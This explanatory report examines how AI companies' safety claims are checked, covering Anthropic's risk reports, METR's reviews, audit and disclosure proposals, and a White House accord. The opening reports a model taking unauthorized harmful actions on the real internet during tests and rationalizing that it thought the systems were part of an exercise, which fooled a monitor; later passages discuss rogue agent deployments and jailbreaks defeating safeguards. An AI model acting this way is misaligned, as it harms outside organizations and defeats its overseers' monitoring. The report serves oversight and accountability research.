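Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Its evidence for that belief was mostly Claude's written reasoning. Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence that it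 was real was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning toward a convenient answer, and that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed."

The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. When the company tested part of the monitoring system described in its August risk report, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. The figure rose to about 50% when Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor. Newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behavior reliably.

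In June, Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, as "very low." That rating was about the risk of catastrophe, so the incidents don't refute it. But Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, so they were weaker evidence for the rating than they had seemed. In a later re-creation of this kind of test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that both rates are probably inflated because the test was designed to provoke bad behavior.

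A fifth case had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how self-checking can fail even when a regulator has to approve the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a bad reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

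During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from up to 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing didn't give the FAA certification documents detailing this change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they didn't. They had assessed a weaker system than the one airlines were flying. A safety claim about an AI model can go out of date in the same way if the company changes the model or its safeguards after testing.

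*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and who called the outcome "catastrophic." Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this result and didn't report it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

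In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. But the inspector general found that weaknesses in the established certification process, which Boeing and the FAA had followed, had also left the agency with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

Delegation doesn't usually end this way. The FAA has certified many safe aircraft while relying on manufacturers' employees. It has advantages that an AI regulator lacks, including decades of engineering standards and crash investigators who can recover a flight recorder. Even so, its approval could be only as reliable as the information Boeing passed on.

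### Good reasons for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A full set of biological test questions, with the best answers and the prompts that produced them, could help someone build a weapon. A list of successful jailbreaks would help people get around the safeguards until the company fixed them. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models.

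Security and privacy are also reasons to withhold details. An exact description of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. In July, Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts from its test incidents to protect the organizations that Claude had attacked, though it published the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. Trade secrets are a weaker reason from the public's point of view, but a company that spends billions on research has good reason to keep its methods from competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details should stay confidential and adds that outsiders would need experts to interpret them anyway.

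These reasons justify withholding less than companies sometimes suggest. A company can report how many times it ran a test, on which version of the model and with what margin of error, without revealing any dangerous prompts. Wan and colleagues think companies can also describe their protections against model theft with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies in the index did so, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

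A good reason for secrecy doesn't make the hidden evidence stronger. If a company can't publish its weapons tests, readers still have to trust its account of the results. In response to the objection that some evidence must stay secret, Vishwarupe and colleagues say that a qualified independent reviewer can examine material the public can't see. If even that is impossible, they think the company should make a narrower claim. For example, it could say that its staff saw no sign of danger, but it shouldn't use the hidden tests to argue that the model is below a threshold.

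### Unchecked claims and false ones

A claim that no outsider has checked may still be true. In the calculation above, the unchecked claim raised the reader's confidence slightly, and 92% of the models with such a claim were safe. A critic who says "nobody has verified this" has given a reason to rely on the claim less, but no evidence that the model is dangerous.

A company's refusal to let outsiders check a claim can be evidence against the claim, depending on how much harm the check could do. If the company could settle a question by releasing a harmless number and doesn't, readers may reasonably suspect that the number is bad. They can infer much less when a company withholds instructions for making a virus, since a company with excellent results would withhold those too. But a company with bad results can give the same excuse.

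A reviewer with access to unpublished evidence can sometimes tell whether a claim is well supported, and the answer may differ between claims in the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

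## What outside reviewers found

Before November, METR had judged Anthropic's claim about automated research once, in the version that appeared in the February risk report. The claim concerns models that can do the work of AI researchers. Such models could help build better ones, and progress might then outpace safety work and government oversight.

### A survey of 16 people

In February, Anthropic called the risk of this kind of catastrophe very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and was therefore not close to automating research in AI or other important fields.

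Models had already saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for such abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

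METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, treats this as a significant weakness, because even 16 reassuring answers would have left the chance anywhere between 0% and 50%. Five of the 16 employees initially answered differently. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

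One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. METR dropped the objection from a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It recommended that people read the original review.

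How Anthropic collected the other answers matters more than the miscounted one. It followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk, so any changes could only make the result more reassuring. The questionnaire also introduced the key question as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." METR, which had only summaries of the conversations, saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

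Employees may also misjudge how much AI can do for them. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. In April, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research raised a concern about another Anthropic survey in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It objected that Anthropic seemed to be claiming a fourfold gain in productivity but had published almost nothing about the survey behind the claim.

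METR also raised an objection that better survey data wouldn't have answered. If models did all the programming, ran every experiment and analyzed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, AI research wouldn't be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously. So even if a model can't replace researchers, it might still cause the danger Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic had also assumed that models would automate AI research before other risky fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

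METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and partly because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

The agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR sent Anthropic a draft in April, the same month Anthropic announced the much stronger Mythos Preview.

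### A threshold based on speed

Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research between the February and August reports. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold under that version. Either a model can do the work of the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years at the baseline rate.

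Anthropic compares that doubling with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more. This second route covers the case METR had raised, in which AI greatly accelerates research while people remain in charge.

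Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its study of Anthropic. She starts from the fact that models improve through both greater computing power and better methods. Suppose each originally accounted for half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate. Methods then have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

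0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2.

If methods accounted for two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important in a standard economic model, the improvement in methods grows with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra's rough guess is 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12, though such self-reports share some of the problems of the February survey.

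In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low." It is unclear whether this was an increase, because the February report used both "very low" and "low for the time being." *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* treats the rating as unchanged but notes that Anthropic was less confident in it because its best tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production software.

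In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

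### METR's study of the acceleration

From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic provided METR with test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It published its findings on November 5.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that the evidence from released models alone was ambiguous, since it could have meant a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that the scores of internal models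 don't fit that explanation.

In its separate review of the August risk report, METR asked whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by July 15, the date the report covered. One indicator in the private version implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2" and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold. But most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

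METR's estimate for October could be off by a third or more in either direction, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The phrase "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been literally true, but it implied a margin that the evidence didn't support.

METR could still agree that the catastrophic risk was low because the threshold is only an early warning. Crossing it would mean that dangerous acceleration might be close, not that July's models could cause a catastrophe.

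Cotra concluded from the public material that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Her view is compatible with her colleagues' because their doubts were about July. Neither she nor Mowshowitz could see the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

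That is a serious reason in this case, because publishing ways to speed up research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw none that would prevent progress from speeding up further. The public cannot check that conclusion, although it matters more for the future than the current speed does. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, but it might not be conclusive, because METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

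AP (2026) summarized the study as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That summary fairly describes the central estimate but leaves out the wide range and the limitation to well-specified tasks.

### Meeting the threshold by forecast

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and it updated its assessment of the threshold in filings for investors, first in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner compared the successive versions.

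| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original S-1 | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and might notice a significant acceleration only afterward |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterward |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
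| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card concerned one model, while Anthropic based the November 10 determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress." The policy allows this because the threshold applies to a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect."

Basing a warning on forecasts makes sense because test scores show faster progress only after a company has finished the research behind it. A company that waited for clear scores would act late. Anthropic admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterward, which supports this approach.

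Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, though. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some forecasts but couldn't describe them because of the redactions. Anthropic's statement also isn't clearly an admission against its own interests. Readers may be inclined to believe it because it is bad news about safety, but investors could read it as good news about the company's research.

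Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only the company's safety documents would have read on November 9 that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, and could have missed the next day's news.

Meeting the threshold triggers several plans. Anthropic intends to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and internal tests that find more jailbreaks than its outside bug hunters do. None of these plans includes a pause, and on November 10 Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications."

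On November 30, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This costly step suggests that Anthropic took the acceleration seriously. But the threshold is about AI speeding up research inside the company, which a pause in general release doesn't by itself prevent.

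### The claim about misaligned models

In August, Anthropic also claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training.

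The outside reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They thought some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mostly because of limits on what the company's models could secretly do, but only the first of Anthropic's eight main claims was about those limits. Most of the others were about how likely the models were to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent harm.

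METR had reached a similar verdict in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but considered several supporting claims weak. It worried that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the alignment results, and it had noticed some mild misbehavior that the tests missed. Weeks of public use without a major incident made METR more confident. For the review, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

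### Four companies at once

Reviews like these depend on a company first publishing an argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR instead assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, whether or not they were about to release anything. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

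METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It looked at whether agents had the means, whether they might try and whether the companies' protections would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

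The companies had no right to veto this report, but METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before that company approved the use of its private information. The public therefore wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymize private information, and METR disclosed that they had done so only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

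METR disclosed how its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These compromises probably helped to get four competitors into one study, but they limit its use. For example, a customer can't use it to find out whether Google's internal safeguards are better than Meta's.

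### A test by two governments

Government institutes have mostly tested models themselves instead of reviewing companies' safety arguments. In November 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes, both since renamed, published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after its release. They had received access to the model under voluntary arrangements and given Anthropic their findings before the release. Some of the test questions stayed private.

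Among other things, the institutes tried publicly available jailbreaks on the model's built-in safeguards. The US institute got past them in most cases, and the UK institute could do so routinely. Anthropic wasn't relying on safeguards to justify release at the time, so the result didn't refute a safety claim. It would have been much more damaging six months later, when Anthropic justified releasing Opus 4 by arguing that its safeguards would hold. An advantage of the institutes' method is that people can agree on whether a jailbreak worked even if they disagree about the company's reasoning. But the method can't settle questions such as whether AI has doubled the pace of research, because the answer depends on the company's internal records.

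### What the companies controlled

METR's four main assessments differed in how much it saw and how much power the companies kept.

| Assessment | What METR saw | Companies' power over publication | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | A private supplement, the survey questions and answers to METR's questions | Anthropic could veto or redact, but made no redactions | Internal tests, full survey results and data on research speed |
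| May, four companies | Internal models and information about their use | Companies could redact or leave silently, but not veto | Some supporting details |
| October, misalignment | Only the internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but made no redactions | Examples missing from the public risk report |
| November, automated research | Extensive internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

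A company's unused veto over publication is hard to evaluate because the public sees only the reviews the company allowed. The May arrangement reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the February report. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why. The four-company study lacked this protection because a company could leave without the public being told.

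Anthropic had even more control over a shorter assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September. METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary for the system card, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final version. METR was not paid for the work, but it discloses that it accepts free access and computing credits from AI companies.

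Greater access didn't make the evidence more public. The October review used a single document and had no redactions. The November study used far more internal data, but redactions removed most of its best evidence. This is partly unavoidable, because a reviewer who sees more confidential material has to withhold more. The November verdict was better informed than the October one, but outsiders could check less of the reasoning behind it.

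### Right conclusions, weak arguments

In March, May and October, METR accepted Anthropic's rating but not all of the argument for it. In November it accepted the rating again but disputed how far Anthropic had been from the threshold.

A customer who relied only on the February rating came to no harm, since Opus 4.6 doesn't appear to have automated any dangerous research. But Anthropic's executives approved the rating before the months of public use that helped persuade METR. They did have more evidence than the public, including examples of the model's mistakes and its scores on a broad capability index. METR found this material useful but still wanted outside evidence before calling the risk very low.

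When a company decides whether to release a new model, the public hasn't used it yet, and if the model stays inside the company, the public never will. A safety argument that needs months of uneventful use to become convincing therefore can't justify the decision to begin that use.

METR didn't rate any of its May objections as critical, and Anthropic chose to invite a reviewer that might embarrass it. Anthropic could also reasonably argue that experts often know more than they can put in a report. But getting the answer right each time is weak evidence that its methods are sound, because almost any method will give the correct answer about a model far below a threshold. The February survey would have faced a real test only with a model that could nearly replace a researcher, and its coarse answers would have been least useful then.

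Laws against false statements also fail to cover weak arguments. The February rating was probably true, so a regulator could hardly punish Anthropic for it, however poor the evidence was. The sentence about the survey was inaccurate, but it concerned one missing answer that didn't change METR's conclusion.

The pattern comes from one reviewer that mostly examined one company, so it may not hold across the industry. An organization that depends on companies for access may also find it easier to criticize their arguments than to reject their conclusions. But METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account of the acceleration, which suggests it was willing to disagree on an important point.

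METR's agreements can also become outdated. In October it agreed that the misalignment risk was low mainly because of what Anthropic's models couldn't yet do. Two weeks later it reported that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's agreement therefore supports a claim about a later model only if the old limits still apply.

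## Ways to make safety claims checkable

METR negotiated separate terms for each of its reviews, and the companies could have refused every review. Making outside checks routine requires settling the terms in advance, most importantly what the reviewer sees, who appoints and pays the reviewer, who controls publication, and what happens if the claim fails the check.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, is mostly about what the reviewer sees. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a company's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. It describes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), and at higher levels the auditor relies less on the company's word. Several of the authors work for organizations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, so they know the work but also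 have an interest in seeing more of it done.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with the option to turn filters off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
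| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of release decisions, staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
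| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs her own tests but largely accepts what the company tells her about everything else. At AAL-2, she also reruns a sample of the company's tests, which could expose cherry-picked results, and confirms that customers are using the model she examined. AAL-4 should work even against a company determined to cheat. The authors borrowed that standard from arms control and think it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

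The two highest levels aren't feasible yet. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-2 audit would cost at least as much as California's maximum penalty for one violation, so the threat of a fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for the audit.

The authors want auditors to examine whole companies because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. She might examine the best-behaved product and never see a riskier internal one. The company might change a filter after she leaves, or it might guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly.

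The paper also proposes that each of an audit's conclusions list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards in use. A conclusion would lapse or need review when one of those conditions changed. That would prevent a company from citing METR's agreement about one model as support for a much stronger successor.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues ask what a company may claim given what it is willing to show. They propose that anyone submitting a paper with frontier safety claims to the NeurIPS conference attach an inventory of those claims. For each claim, submitters would state its scope, the material needed to check it and any important uncertainty, such as uncertainty caused by changes to the model since the tests. They would also assign the claim to a disclosure tier.

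The default is public disclosure, where the authors release their prompts, code, scoring rules and exact model version, with instructions for rerunning the test. The claim then has the same standing as any other experimental result.

*Controlled* disclosure is for material that would be dangerous to publish. A confidential panel or approved independent auditors examine the material. The public gets a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers saw. Such evidence can support a strong but qualified claim.

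If the authors can't show the material even in confidence, the evidence is *restricted*, and they have to weaken the claim. They may still mention the work as background, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that the tests support release. A paper whose main result depends on restricted evidence would not qualify as an empirical safety paper at NeurIPS.

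Under this rule, a company has to show a test to somebody or claim less, whereas without it the company can get as much credit for a hidden test as for a published one. Companies might respond by exaggerating how sensitive their material is, so reviewers would check the choice of disclosure tier and could move a claim from controlled to public disclosure.

The proposal's main limitation is that it covers only conference papers. Companies can publish safety claims without a conference's approval, whether in a statement like OpenAI's about Astra's safeguards or in an Anthropic risk report. The rule would affect those documents only if regulators, auditors or large customers also adopted it.

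### Applying both schemes to one claim

Suppose a company says that its model, with safeguards, gives no significant help with biological weapons. Someone making an inventory would first break this into smaller claims: that the model did poorly on certain tasks, that experts found its advice of limited use, that filters stop most dangerous requests, and that the filters cover every way of accessing the model.

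The company could publish the number of trials, the model version, the cut-offs and the results on harmless stand-in tasks. The dangerous questions and the experts' conversations with the model would need controlled disclosure. If some tests drew on classified information that no outside reviewer could see, the company could mention them but couldn't rely on them to justify the release.

How much a reviewer could then confirm depends on the assurance level.

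| Level | What the auditor would do | The most she could reasonably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Run her own biology tests for a few weeks, with the filters on and off | "We found no significant help in our tests of this version." |
| AAL-2 | Rerun some of the company's tests, read its full argument and interview staff | "The company ran the sampled tests as described, and customers are using the model it tested." |
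| AAL-3 | Examine every known route to the model and monitor changes | "The filters cover the known routes, and we would probably notice if one lapsed." |
| AAL-4 | Look for hidden models and falsified records | "This holds even if the company tried to deceive us." |

Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap shows the difference between these levels. An AAL-1 auditor testing the public version of Claude would have found working filters. An AAL-2 auditor would have found the gap only if her sample had included the contractors' platforms. An AAL-3 audit would have covered those platforms from the start, and continuous monitoring should have caught the problem much sooner.

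Even an AAL-4 audit doesn't establish the original claim. The auditor could prove that the company ran every test honestly and still not know whether a skilled biologist with better prompts would get significant help from the model.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR worked from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this among the first AAL-1 audits.

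Anthropic went much further in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access.

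Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

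Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are better than those for METR's review of misalignment risk that same month, which gave Anthropic a veto and drew only on the internal risk report. Embedded researchers can also ask about things a company never thought to put in a report. Someone who can look through internal systems and talk to the engineers can much more easily find a software flag that turns off filters for contractors.

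METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic began before the October announcement and used broader redaction terms, so it doesn't show how well the narrower October categories work. According to METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study. METR could say whether its conclusions depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

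Secrecy can leave readers having to trust a company's reviewer instead of the company itself. On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing information. White (2026) wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

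Byrne was in effect asking for controlled disclosure. Anthropic's argument that the information could speed up other AI developers is a good reason not to publish it, but a weaker reason not to show it to a committee in confidence. A leak would still be hard to undo, and the committee would probably need technical advisers to interpret the evidence.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

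### Arrangements at other companies

METR reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also taken part in its pilot risk assessments. Its joint study of four companies covered a single month, while the access at Anthropic is ongoing.

METR also investigated OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in and published its findings in August. An investigation like this starts from a known failure, so the reviewer has a specific event to explain. Routine embedded work is more useful for finding problems before they hurt anybody.

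OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed the safety of each other's models. A competitor has the necessary expertise and little reason to be lenient, but it may have commercial reasons to be unfair. Developers also have good reason not to show a competitor their trade secrets, which limits how deep such an assessment can go.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence." The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

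1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
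4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord has no legal force, though its text allows that the measures could later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

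The signers also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a deadline for external auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

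The companies are due to choose their auditors before they finish writing the standard that the auditors need to audit against. The auditors might help improve the standard, but a company could also pick an auditor whose methods it already likes.

A group run by the companies would have the most technical knowledge and could move quickly. But its members would be writing the standards they had to meet, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it wrote and interpreted the standard for its own safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would have final approval over its standards.

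| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Who appoints and pays | Who controls publication | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-2 audit (proposed) | Some model internals, internal documents and staff | The company may pay, but not for a particular result | The public may get a redacted version; the board gets all of it | The auditor withdraws or downgrades the conclusion |
| Controlled disclosure at NeurIPS (proposed) | The confidential test material | The conference supplies a panel or approves auditors | The authors publish a summary and justify redactions | The authors narrow the claim, and the conference can impose sanctions |
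| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, documents and staff | Anthropic chose METR, whose money comes from donors | METR, apart from redactions in set categories | METR can tell the public |
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | The company | The auditor reports to a board committee | The committee makes sure the company fixes the problem |

None of these arrangements lets the reviewer stop a release or fine the company. Those powers come from law, and only the EU's regulator can order a company to withdraw a model.

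### Can a reviewer be independent without legal power?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and a bank has no such power over its examiners.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself.

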